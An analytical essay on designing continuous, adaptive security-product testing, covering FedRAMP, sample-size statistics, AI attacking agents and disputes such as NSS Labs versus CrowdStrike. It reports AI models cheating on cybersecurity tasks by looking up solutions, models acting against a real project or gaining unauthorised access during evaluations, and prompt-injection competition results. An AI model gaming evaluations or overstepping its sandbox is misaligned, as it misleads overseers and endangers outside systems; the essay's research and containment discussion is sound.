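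FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, combines frequent checks by cloud providers with occasional outside assessments. Its *Persistent Validation and Assessment* set out pilot rules for 20x, a newer, more automated route to certification. Providers had to check the security of their machines at least every seven days, or every three at a higher level of certification, and treat any problem they found, or any failure of the checking process, as a vulnerability. Outside assessors examined whether these checks were sound and covered the whole service, and could not simply accept screenshots as evidence.

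FedRAMP has since replaced the pilot rules. Under the current rules, *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires an independent assessment at least once a year for all but the lowest class of certification. It separates evidence that a safeguard is in place from evidence that it works. For a firewall, a provider must show both that the blocking rules exist and that the firewall is blocking traffic. This goes further than checking documents, but it is a weaker test than attacking the firewall, because a firewall could block a million unwanted connections a day and still miss the one that carries an exploit.

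FedRAMP's older route, Rev5, includes yearly red-team exercises for its two highest classes. It also requires assessors to recheck any safeguard that did badly in the previous assessment. This is a form of fix verification, though the recheck may come a year later.

The 20x route is still small. FedRAMP (2026) received 14 qualifying submissions for the second phase of its pilot and found that providers could build automated checks into their existing tools. By 3 November, the AI company Perplexity had become the first to obtain a full Class C certificate, roughly the old "moderate" level (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*).

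| Scheme | Who checks | Independent? | How often | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring anti-malware tests | Laboratory | Yes, though some vendors pay fees | Several rounds a year | Effectiveness |
| Customers' attack simulations | Customer, sometimes with a vendor's tool | No | Whenever the customer chooses | Effectiveness in one network |
| NIST cryptographic validation | Accredited laboratory, then government reviewers | Yes | At each submission | Compliance |
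| FedRAMP 20x | Provider, then outside assessor | Only the outside assessment | Frequent self-checks, yearly assessment | Compliance, with some evidence of effectiveness |

A testing scheme for security products could divide the work as FedRAMP does. Vendors would run a standard set of attacks on their own products every few days, and a laboratory would audit those tests and, less often, carry out surprise attacks of its own. This would produce far more data than a laboratory could gather alone, but between audits, buyers would again have to trust the vendor's figures.

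## Can a test adapt to each product and still be repeatable?

Liles wants adaptive testing and repeatable evidence, but the more freely an attacker adapts, the harder the test is to repeat. Suppose an attacker emails a malicious attachment to an employee. Product A misses it, and the attacker copies the customer database. Product B blocks the attachment, so the attacker tries an infected web page, then a malicious script, and finally gets in with a stolen password. Both products have failed, although B stopped three attacks and A stopped none. The test doesn't show how A would have handled the web page or the script, because the attacker never had to try them.

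A laboratory could avoid this by running the same four attacks against both products, whatever happens, but vendors could then prepare for them.

Researchers who test AI agents face a similar choice between fixed and adaptive tests when they study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page for an agent to follow. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that most reported success rates for these attacks come from fixed sets of attacks, and that adaptive tests have repeatedly overturned those results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, concluded from its experiments that evaluations need to be adaptive and that testers should keep improving and expanding the frameworks they share.

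A laboratory could make an adaptive test repeatable by giving every product the same attacker under the same rules. Two chess players can be compared in a similar way if each plays many games against the same opponent, even though no two games are alike. Another laboratory that repeated the test would see different attacks but should get a similar success rate. This works only if the attacker stays the same and there are enough runs to average out chance.

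### Why AI attackers vary

A language model writes its output piece by piece, usually choosing each piece at random from several likely ones, so an agent built on it can take different steps in two runs with identical instructions. If an agent makes ten decisions during an attack and takes its usual option 90% of the time, it follows its usual path in only 35% of runs (0.9¹⁰). Small network delays can also change the information the agent receives and what it does next. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on the Zero Energy range took about a third of its median time.

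Switching to another model can change the test much more. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that the security company Echo had three AI models search the same code for vulnerabilities, using the same software and checking process. After Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, 121 potential flaws remained. Only one had been found by all three models, 20 by two models, and the other 100 by a single model. Some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs, and the models were reading code, not attacking a protected network. Still, a laboratory that replaced its attacking model could try largely different attacks.

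A model's performance also depends on the software that gives it tools and manages its work. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) reports that performance in attack-and-defence contests varied by a factor of up to 2.6, depending on how well this software suited the model.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a product would stop a share *p* of attacks in the long run, and a laboratory measures this share in *n* independent runs. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

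√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For a product that stops 90% of attacks, 40 runs give a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 40) = 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points. In 95% of such tests, the measured rate will fall within about two standard errors of the true one, or between 81% and 99%.

A comparison between two products is less certain because both rates contain errors. Statisticians commonly design a test so that it wrongly reports a difference between equal products only 5% of the time (5% significance) and detects a real difference 80% of the time (80% power). To achieve both, the true difference must be about 2.8 times its own standard error. For products that stop 90% and 95% of attacks, this means

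0.05 = 2.8 × √((0.9 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.05) / *n*)

which gives *n* ≈ 430 runs for each product. The number depends heavily on the size of the difference:

| True rates of the two products | Runs needed for each |
|---|---|
| 94% and 95% | About 8,200 |
| 90% and 95% | About 430 |
| 80% and 95% | About 73 |
| 70% and 95% | About 33 |

With 40 runs each, a laboratory can therefore reliably distinguish a product that stops 95% of attacks from one that stops 70%, but not from one that stops 90%. The 90% product would get the higher score about one time in seven, and the two would tie about one time in eight. Even a product that stops only 93% of attacks in the long run has about a 5% chance of stopping all 40.

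The hypothetical product in the previous section stopped 28 of 40 attacks, and 29 after its first repair. That is a gain of 2.5 percentage points, but the standard error is about seven, so the extra success provides almost no evidence about the product's overall protection.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large collection of successful attacks may contain the same one many times. Suppose a laboratory runs each of 40 attacks 11 times, for 440 runs in total. If the correlation between runs of the same attack is 0.5, the 440 runs provide only as much information as 440 / (1 + 10 × 0.5) ≈ 73 independent runs. A laboratory should therefore report the number of different attacks as well as the number of runs.

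When two products face the same fixed attacks, the laboratory can ignore those that both stopped or both missed and compare the products on the rest. In the best case, a product that stops 95% of attacks stops everything that a 90% product stops, plus another 5%. About 160 shared attacks would then be enough to tell them apart, instead of 430 separate runs for each product. An adaptive test loses most of this advantage because the products face different attacks.

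Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) shows that even a large number of runs can leave few for each combination of defence and attacker. Tracebit, which sells decoys for detecting intruders, tested nine kinds of trap against seven AI models in 773 simulated attacks in Amazon's cloud. This is closer to a product test than most research on AI agents, since it measured how a defence affected an attacker. But nine traps and seven models make 63 combinations, so each combination got about 12 runs if the runs were evenly divided. At a 50% success rate, the standard error for 12 runs is 14 percentage points. Results averaged over all the models would be much more precise than results for one trap and one model.

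Time is another limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy was 15.4 hours per run. If each run took that long, 430 runs would take 276 days on one network, or about four weeks on ten identical copies.

### A fixed core and an adaptive part

A laboratory could run a fixed core of attacks against every product and then have an adaptive attacker test each one. It should publish the two scores separately, because the core score is useful for comparing products and tracking changes, while the adaptive score shows how a product performs against an attacker who keeps trying.

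Testers can also compare the two scores to check whether vendors have tuned their products to the core attacks. If a product's core score rises from 85% to 97% in a year while its adaptive score stays at 70%, the vendor may have prepared for the known attacks without improving protection much in general. This check works only if the adaptive attacker hasn't changed, because a stronger one could produce the same pattern.

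Results from a large prompt injection competition may help testers choose attacks for the core. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 AI models, and 8,648 succeeded. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks that worked on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. If security products behave similarly, a core of attacks that beat the best products would be more informative than a core of attacks that beat the worst. Nobody has shown that security products do behave this way, and the competition only tested attempts to mislead AI models. Its participants could also see the whole conversation, which a real attacker often can't.

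The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least resistant. The practical risk depends on how many times an attacker can try. The table shows the chance of at least one success, assuming for simplicity that all attempts are independent and equally likely to work.

| Attempts allowed | Success rate of 0.5% per attempt | Success rate of 8.5% per attempt |
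|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 5% | 59% |
| 100 | 39% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 99% | Almost 100% |

The two models look very different when the attacker gets ten attempts, but both almost always fail when it gets 1,000. Testers running an adaptive test therefore have to give the attacker the same budget against every product and publish that budget.

Equal budgets are hard to define. A faster model gets more attempts within an eight-hour limit, and every price cut gives the attacker more attempts within a $200 limit. A time limit can also make a product that only slows the attacker look more protective than it is. If every command takes twice as long, the agent may run out of time before it reaches the data, although a patient intruder would eventually get there. Tracebit separately scores whether a trap stops an agent or only delays it. A laboratory could make the same distinction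 by extending some of the runs that end at the time limit.

In *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, Salbego (2026) tested 14 AI models with adaptive attacks, changing one factor at a time and holding the others constant. In a product test, the laboratory would change only the product and keep the attacker, its budget and the network the same. Salbego's study measured the models' resistance to hidden instructions, so its results can't be used to rank firewalls or endpoint products.

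### Keeping attacks secret

Another way to stop vendors from learning a fixed test is to hide part of it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) did this in its Deception Benchmark, which measures whether AI models can tell vulnerable code from code that only looks risky. *The state of AI for security* explains that AWS published all 14,822 code samples but withheld the answers. AWS scores only 9,695 of the samples and mixes in the other 5,127, which makes it harder for developers to tune a model to the benchmark.

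A test of security products can't easily keep its attacks secret, because a product has to encounter an attack to stop it. Many products send suspicious files to their vendor's servers, so the vendor may have a copy within seconds. Disconnecting the products from those servers would keep the attacks secret but also remove part of the protection customers get. The laboratory could instead use each secret attack against all the products at the same time, then retire and publish it so that outsiders can check the result.

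The next round would then need new attacks, which might be easier or harder. To limit this, the laboratory could prepare attacks for several rounds at once and divide them at random, so that no round is systematically harder. But the last round's attacks would be old by the time the laboratory ran them, which is a serious drawback if attackers' methods are changing quickly.

The benchmark's results are also a warning about false alarms. AWS tested 12 models in two ways, once by asking directly whether code was vulnerable and once with "proof-of-exploit" instructions. About half the samples were safe. A few of the results:

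| Model | Instructions | Safe samples flagged | Vulnerable samples missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Direct | 81.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Proof of exploit | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proof of exploit | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Proof of exploit | 24.9% | 16.8% |

No model kept both error rates below 10%, which AWS considers the minimum requirement for practical use. Changing the instructions cut GPT-5.4's false alarm rate by about 71 percentage points but made it miss many more real flaws. A laboratory that used a model to attack products or judge their responses would therefore need to keep its instructions fixed as well. Newer versions weren't always better, since GPT-5.6 Sol raised more false alarms than GPT-5.4 under the same proof-of-exploit instructions.

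These error rates don't apply directly to security products. The company kept only samples that models found difficult, and it allowed each model a single answer without tools. It also didn't test GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra. Product testers can still borrow the method of pairing dangerous cases with nearly identical harmless ones. In some pairs the code is the same and only its surroundings differ, for example because a network rule blocks the attack. A laboratory could test whether a product distinguishes an administrator's remote login from an intruder's.

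The labels in such a test need checking too. When reviewers disagreed about a sample, AWS moved it to the unscored group instead of changing its label. Reviewers found no errors in 100 randomly chosen scored samples, a result still consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%.

### Freezing the attacker

To compare results over time, a laboratory can keep using the same version of its attacking model, with the same instructions, tools and surrounding software. If it rents the model from an AI company, that company may change or withdraw it. The laboratory can keep a model indefinitely if it can download the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Such models are also realistic for some tests, because the NCSC found that real attackers were using cheap open models.

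But a frozen attacker gradually becomes less like the attackers that customers face. The laboratory eventually has to replace it, and should then run the old and new attackers side by side. In the invented results below, the laboratory tests a saved spring version of a product and the current autumn version against both attackers.

| Product version | Attacks stopped, old attacker | Attacks stopped, new attacker |
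|---|---|---|
| Spring | 85% | 65% |
| Autumn | 93% | 75% |

The product improved against both attackers, but a buyer who saw only the spring result with the old attacker and the autumn result with the new one would think that protection had fallen from 85% to 75%. The laboratory can compare the two versions against both attackers only if the spring version still works as it did in spring, which may be impossible if part of it runs on the vendor's servers.

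Cisco released a tool on 2 December 2026 that could help laboratories choose an attacker. *Sec-ACE* (Yang and Karbasi, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,294 tasks in which AI agents solve hacking puzzles, exploit vulnerable systems, investigate break-ins and repair flaws. Each agent works in an isolated environment with limited resources. The software records every step, including the time, cost and tools used, so others can compare models or check whether a system has improved.

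None of the 28 models was best at every kind of work, and none solved more than 79% of the hacking puzzles. Ten models had no results for offensive tasks, eight of them because their providers refused such tasks or didn't serve the model. The ten models had seven of the eight best scores for defence. A laboratory may therefore be unable to use some of the most capable models as attackers, and a test limited to the models it can use could underestimate what an attacker with fewer restrictions can do.

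Sec-ACE's repair tasks resemble fix verification. An AI model judges whether the patch removes the flaw, and Sec-ACE also reports whether the known exploit still works and whether the patched program passes tests that the agent couldn't see. Sec-ACE measures how well agents do security work, so a model that scores well may be a good candidate for a laboratory's attacker, but the score doesn't measure whether a firewall or endpoint product would stop it.

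### Replaying a recorded attack

A laboratory can make an adaptive attack repeatable by recording it and replaying the same steps after the vendor releases a repair, but only while the product responds roughly as it did before. In the example with the stolen password, the attacker might first have found the password in a file. If the repaired product blocks access to that file, the recorded login may still succeed because the recording already contains the password. The replay would then show a failure that a real attacker might never have been able to cause. A repair could also wrongly appear to work if the login fails only because the file server has moved to a new address. The laboratory should therefore first replay the recording against the old version to confirm that the attack still works, and then let the attacker adapt again from the point where the repaired product responds differently.

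The security company Gray Swan combined replay and adaptation when it tested an AI model called Beam. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company collected 85 recordings of agents at work, replayed each one up to the point where an attacker could insert text, and had its own attacking agent write the insertion. Every model therefore starts from the same situation but can face a different attack. The report warns that a recording made with one model can lead to unexpected behaviour in another. It also says that comparisons between models require caution because Gray Swan had trained its attacker against Anthropic's Claude models. A laboratory that developed its attacker mainly against one vendor's product could likewise be unfair to that vendor, because the attacker would have had more practice against that product.

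Somebody also has to check that recorded successes are genuine. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 AI models on cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of successes involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions. Explicitly telling the models not to cheat reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. In a product test, an agent that found the answer outside the test network would appear to have gotten past the product when it hadn't.

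### Keeping the attacker inside the test

An attacker that chooses its own steps can also choose a target outside the laboratory. In July 2026, an AI model acted against a real software project during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported that no harm resulted. AWS notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have also reported models gaining unauthorised access to working systems during evaluations. The network therefore has to prevent the agent from leaving the test, because an instruction to stay within it is not enough.

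Full isolation would be safest, but many security products must reach their vendor's servers to work normally. A laboratory could block all outgoing connections except those from the product to a short list of approved addresses, and give the attacker simulated websites and email accounts instead of real ones. The test network should contain no real passwords or customer data. The barrier around it has to be separate from the product under test, because the test is meant to find out whether that product fails.

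The laboratory should keep its controls and records on machines the agent can't reach, set firm limits on time and spending, and have someone watching who can cut the connection immediately. Before the first run, it should test the barrier with an ordinary program that tries to reach forbidden addresses. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the attacking model, because a more capable model may get through a barrier that contained the previous one.

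These precautions make the test somewhat less realistic. A simulated email service won't behave exactly like a real one, and an attack that depends on an outside website may fail for reasons unrelated to the product. The laboratory can detect some of these failures by first running the attack on an unprotected machine behind the same barrier.

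## Who would pay, and could the testers stay independent?

Hundreds of attack runs, duplicate networks and people to watch the attacker all cost money. Vendors have traditionally paid for tests of security products, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Abrupt Shutdown Leaves Many Unanswered Questions* (2020). This gives a laboratory a reason to please the companies whose products it judges. A continuous programme would need those companies' cooperation for years, rather than the few weeks of a single test.

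### How laboratories earn money

NSS Labs, the Texas laboratory where Liles once worked, got most of its revenue from vendors. Vendors paid it for private tests of their own products and kept the results confidential. NSS also ran public "group tests" of competing products, which vendors could join without paying. Its founder, Bob Walder, told Dark Reading that the company covered the cost of the group tests itself. It then sold the reports. In 2017 a comparison of endpoint products cost $2,500, or $750 for one company's results, according to the Orange County Business Journal's *CrowdStrike’s Effort to Block Industry Report Fails*.

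Private tests help a vendor's engineers find weaknesses, but buyers don't see the results. A laboratory that depends on this work has a reason not to annoy its clients in public tests. The vendor Endgame, now part of Elastic, openly said it paid testers. Elastic's *Transparency In Third-Party Testing* argues that payment is acceptable if both sides are open about it. *The (testing) world turned upside down* (2017), a paper for a Virus Bulletin conference, similarly argues that a laboratory can work closely with a vendor and still be independent.

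A laboratory can also charge vendors for permission to advertise a good result. Suppose it charges $20,000 per product to use its logo. If it makes the test harder and only six products pass instead of 12, it loses $120,000.

A laboratory that sells reports is answerable to its buyers, but many potential buyers can learn the main results for free. After the 2017 test, the vendor Cylance announced its "Recommended" rating in a press release, and the Orange County Business Journal reported that CrowdStrike had come 12th out of 13. At $2,500 a copy, NSS would have had to sell 400 full reports to raise $1 million.

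Public money reduces dependence on both groups. AV-Comparatives receives funds from the European Union and the regional government of Tyrol, and the University of Innsbruck contributes to joint projects, according to AV-Comparatives' *How are we funded*. Magazines and private companies also commission tests. The laboratory describes subsidies as an important part of its income, publishes its results for free, and accepts no advertising. A laboratory funded this way depends instead on grant conditions and government budgets.

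### What continuous testing adds to the bill

Liles leaves the cost of continuous assurance as a question for research. At a minimum, a laboratory would have to maintain its simulated networks all year, pay for product licences, and employ people to write new attacks, check results and answer vendors' objections.

Using AI attackers adds computing costs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy range was $168 per run. If the average cost were similar, the 430 runs needed to distinguish a product that stops 90% of attacks from one that stops 95% would cost about $72,000 per product for the model alone. Attacks on one product might be much shorter than an attack on a whole network, which would lower the cost. Prices can also fall quickly. The same number of runs with GPT-6 Astra, at a median of $429 each, would cost about $184,000.

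Retests can take as much work as the original test. In the hospital example, checking the repair of one failure took 43 attacks, compared with 40 in the original test. Of those 43, 15 tested the three attempted repairs and 28 were reruns of earlier attacks.

Automation would save the most money on this kind of repetition. AVLab already runs its malware tests unattended, and a laboratory could replay recorded attacks overnight. Automation would save less on disputes, because a person has to decide whether the vendor or the laboratory is right.

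NSS gives some idea of the size of a permanent laboratory. According to Lorek, it had 47 employees in 2020 and a 23,000-square-foot headquarters. But it tested many types of product, so these figures are not an estimate for a continuous programme.

### An earlier attempt at continuous testing

NSS Labs offered continuous testing ten years before Talos proposed it. Its *Cyber Advanced Warning System Brings Continuous Live Exploit Testing to Group Tests* (2016) describes a service called CAWS, which continuously measured how well security products stopped exploits attackers were using at the time. It warned customers when an exploit could get past their products, so they could install a patch sooner or restrict a program's internet access. Subscribers could also follow a product's results after a group test ended.

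NSS justified the service much as Talos does now, arguing that attackers adapt daily and a defence may work one day and fail the next. In July 2016 it offered customers free monitoring of up to three products. It raised $16 million from investors that year, according to SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs ceases operations amid financial turmoil* (2020).

Few companies bought CAWS. Vikram Phatak, the chief executive until 2018, told Dark Reading that the technology was strong but that taking venture capital to develop it had been a mistake. The company struggled to run a software business alongside its testing service. Phatak still saw room for a laboratory that served corporate buyers, though probably not one funded by venture capitalists, because they demand growth.

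Buyers may be more willing to pay now that attackers use AI agents. But CAWS suggests that a useful continuous test may not find enough customers. Buyers would have to value frequent updates enough to pay for them every year instead of waiting for free news of an annual result.

### NSS Labs and CrowdStrike

In April 2016 CrowdStrike hired NSS to test its Falcon endpoint product privately. CrowdStrike thought the tests were inaccurate, and NSS did more work to address its complaints. NSS then announced it would include Falcon in a public test. NSS got the product through another company, although CrowdStrike's licence terms banned outsiders from using it and prohibited "any competitive analysis".

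On 10 February 2017, four days before NSS planned to present the results at the RSA security conference, CrowdStrike asked the US District Court for the District of Delaware to stop publication. In *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc*, the judge refused, reasoning that NSS's business would be in danger if vendors could block every result they disputed. A delayed report might also be worthless, because newer products would have replaced the ones in it. The judge also said that CrowdStrike could instead publish its objections, and that the public would benefit from hearing both sides.

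The judge called the data "likely true" but did not have a full evidentiary record. NSS published the report and gave Falcon a "Caution" rating. NSS retracted the result in May 2019, after the companies reached a confidential settlement. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) reports NSS's explanation that the test was incomplete and that NSS had not properly switched on Falcon's prevention features.

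Outsiders can't tell how much the settlement influenced this wording. If the explanation is right, though, buyers had a misleading result for 27 months. A laboratory that tests continuously could correct the settings and publish a new result within days. It could also repeat the same mistake in every test until someone noticed, so it would need a quick way for vendors to report errors.

NSS's private work for CrowdStrike made the dispute worse. CrowdStrike claimed that the contract for that work prohibited a public test and that NSS had used confidential information from it. A laboratory could avoid such claims by refusing private work from vendors whose products it tests continuously, but it would lose some of the kind of income that paid for NSS's public tests.

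### The antitrust suit and the end of NSS

In September 2018 NSS sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO. It alleged that vendors had agreed to boycott laboratories that did not follow AMTSO's new standard, which requires laboratories to disclose their test plans in advance. NSS argued that this disclosure let vendors adjust their products to the test. It also complained that vendors outnumbered laboratories in AMTSO and could outvote them, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California in *NSS Labs, Inc. v. Symantec Corporation*.

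AMTSO argued that antitrust law gave it special protection as a standards body. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019) urged the court not to assume this, because NSS's allegation of vendor dominance raised a question that needed evidence. The department did not say that a boycott had taken place.

In August 2019 the judge dismissed NSS's claims but allowed it to file an amended complaint. The standard was voluntary, and NSS was still testing without following it. NSS had also failed to show how much of the market the defendants controlled, or how ESET, which had voted against the standard, had joined the alleged conspiracy.

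NSS filed a new complaint in October and withdrew it in December. NSS Labs (2019) said AMTSO had become fairer and more balanced. Symantec's lawyers, Wilson Sonsini (2019), pointed out that NSS withdrew the day before its response to their latest motion was due. No court decided whether the vendors had organised a boycott.

Vendors can weaken a testing programme by leaving it, even if they don't coordinate. If a laboratory charged every vendor the same entry fee and participation fell from 30 vendors to 11, as it did in MITRE's Enterprise evaluation, the laboratory would lose 63% of its fee income.

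NSS closed on 15 October 2020, the same day it told its staff. It blamed the pandemic, but Walder doubted this because people can test products remotely. Phatak blamed trouble at Consecutive, the private equity firm that had bought NSS a year earlier. Former employees told SearchSecurity that money was short before the pandemic and that the antitrust suit had probably been expensive. One told Dark Reading that vendors had lost confidence in the tests, which hurt NSS because it relied on their money.

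CyberRatings.org later acquired NSS's reports and made them free in its Research Library. Old reports can still be useful for research, but customers of a continuous programme would lose the updates they were paying for if the tester closed. Such a programme would need financial reserves or an agreement for another laboratory to take over.

### Qihoo 360's special settings

In 2015 AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin found that the Chinese vendor Qihoo 360 had submitted products for testing with different settings from those its users had. Graham Cluley's *Revealed* quotes their joint statement. The test versions had Bitdefender's detection engine on and Qihoo's own QVM engine off, while the versions generally available in Qihoo's main markets had QVM on and Bitdefender off. The laboratories judged that users would get considerably less protection and probably more false alarms.

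The laboratories revoked all of Qihoo's certifications and rankings for that year. Qihoo responded that Chinese vendors adjust their products for Western laboratories because Westerners behave differently online. It also denied supplying a different version and said it would withdraw from the three laboratories' tests, according to South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*.

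Different settings are not always evidence of cheating. The laboratories also found differences in products from Baidu and Tencent, but accepted the companies' explanations and concluded that the differences gave no advantage. AV-TEST separately found strong evidence that another vendor's product recognised certain files and programs by name and skipped them to do better in AV-TEST's speed test.

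Later results show how much the choice of engine could matter. AV-TEST's *Qihoo 360* lists an October 2017 protection score of 1 for Qihoo's product with its default engine and 4 with engines from Avira and Bitdefender. AV-TEST labelled both configurations, so readers could see which one scored better.

A vendor might find it easier to deceive a laboratory that tests continuously by giving it better protection than customers get. Qihoo admitted directing its product's online queries to servers closer to the laboratories. If a laboratory kept the same network addresses for a year, a dishonest vendor would have plenty of time to recognise them and provide better protection there. The laboratory could check for this by running some of the attacks against a second copy that a customer had installed elsewhere. If the laboratory's copy stopped 95% of the attacks and the customer's copy only 80%,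 the laboratory would have reason to investigate.

### Cisco as a designer of the test

Cisco sells products that a continuous programme would test, and it stands to sell more if buyers fear AI attacks. In July 2026 it told customers that AI had cut the time between a flaw's disclosure and its use in attacks from weeks to days or hours, and urged them to adopt "continuous defense". The warning in Liles's post is therefore also an argument for buying from Cisco. The warning may still be true, but buyers should check it against data from other sources. The data on exploitation speed for the first half of 2026 are mixed.

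A vendor could influence a test through its scoring rules or fees, without falsifying any results. Endgame's warning about vendors' internal tests, that "anyone can score well on a test they write for themselves", would still apply. Cisco sells both firewalls and endpoint products, so a test that rewarded containment across a whole network might suit it better than a company that sells only one of these. High fees would also favour large vendors. A fee of $200,000 a year is 4% of revenue for a company with sales of $5 million, but 0.02% for one with sales of $1 billion. Liles's post contains no scoring rules or fees, so there is no evidence that Cisco wants either arrangement.

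Liles is asking for outsiders to judge Cisco's products, and their conclusions could hurt its sales. Vendors also know how their products work. If NSS had asked CrowdStrike to check Falcon's settings, and CrowdStrike had cooperated, the public test might not have run with prevention features switched off.

Liles's account to Ciminnisi of his disputes with laboratories supports both views. He says he sticks to technical facts and works with the laboratory to fix what went wrong, which is what a laboratory needs when it has made a mistake. But he also describes a very small industry where the same people keep meeting, and says that personal relationships help him in difficult conversations. Other vendors may not have such contacts, and because the conversations are private, buyers can't tell whether evidence or friendship changed a result.

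Vendors also have little reason to report mistakes that help them. Suppose a laboratory makes 20 setup errors, of which ten lower a product's score and ten raise it. If vendors successfully challenge eight of the first ten and none of the others, ten of the 12 remaining errors make products look better than they are. The laboratory could reduce this bias by checking a random selection of good results as carefully as it checks disputed ones.

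### Safeguards and their costs

| Safeguard | Main benefit | Main weakness | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test plans published beforehand | Vendors can spot unfair rules | Vendors can prepare for the attacks | Laboratories and vendors, in staff time |
| Anonymous purchase | Vendors can't supply a special copy | The laboratory may set the product up wrongly | Laboratories, in licence fees and legal risk |
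| Right of reply without a veto | Vendors can correct errors but not suppress results | Disputes take time | Laboratories and vendors, in staff time; buyers, in delay |
| Open evidence | Outsiders can check the score | Attackers may learn from it | Laboratories, which prepare it, and the outsiders who check it |
| Funding by buyers, insurers or governments | The laboratory depends less on vendors | Other funders have interests too | Subscribers, policyholders or taxpayers |

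A laboratory can publish its scoring rules and test settings without revealing the attacks. This would answer most of NSS's objection to advance disclosure and still let vendors check the plan for mistakes.

Buying security products anonymously can be difficult. Some of Qihoo's apparently public downloads had the same special settings as the copies it sent to laboratories, so a laboratory should get its copy from an ordinary customer or reseller. Licence terms may forbid this. NSS complained that such restrictions prevented it from legally buying products for public tests. The Delaware court mentioned a 2016 US law against standard contract terms that prohibit performance assessments, but did not rule that CrowdStrike's terms were void. Sophos has called on vendors to remove excessive restrictions on comparative tests, which would do vendors little harm beyond exposing them to bad results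 they can now prevent.

Anonymous purchase and a right of reply work better together. A laboratory could buy a product secretly, run the attacks, and then show the vendor the settings it used before publishing. If the vendor proved that a setting was wrong, the laboratory would correct it and rerun the affected attacks. This could catch a special version like Qihoo's and a setup error like the one in the Falcon test. After seeing the settings, the vendor would know about that copy, so the laboratory would need another one for the next secret test.

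The vendor's right of reply also needs a deadline. The laboratory could allow ten days for objections, then publish its result together with the vendor's statement. AVLab's rules instead let the laboratory and the vendor agree to withhold a product's results, which protects the vendor but leaves buyers without the information.

Open evidence would let outsiders check these decisions, including whether the laboratory treated similar complaints from different vendors the same way. Someone has to pay for outside reviewers, such as the analyst firms in SE Labs' PIVOT, and a reviewer that sells services to the same vendors has its own conflict of interest.

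Buyers have the strongest interest in accurate results, but CAWS shows that they won't necessarily buy enough subscriptions. Cyber insurers could save money by learning which products prevent claims. But they might prefer to keep the results from competing insurers, and private results would do little for other buyers. Governments can pay for public results, as they partly do at AV-Comparatives, but they might favour domestic vendors or cut the budget.

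If vendors do pay, the laboratory can at least discourage them from leaving after a bad result by having them commit to several years of payments. Suppose each vendor commits to paying $100,000 a year for three years. One that leaves after the first year would still owe $200,000, which the laboratory could use to buy the product anonymously and continue testing it.
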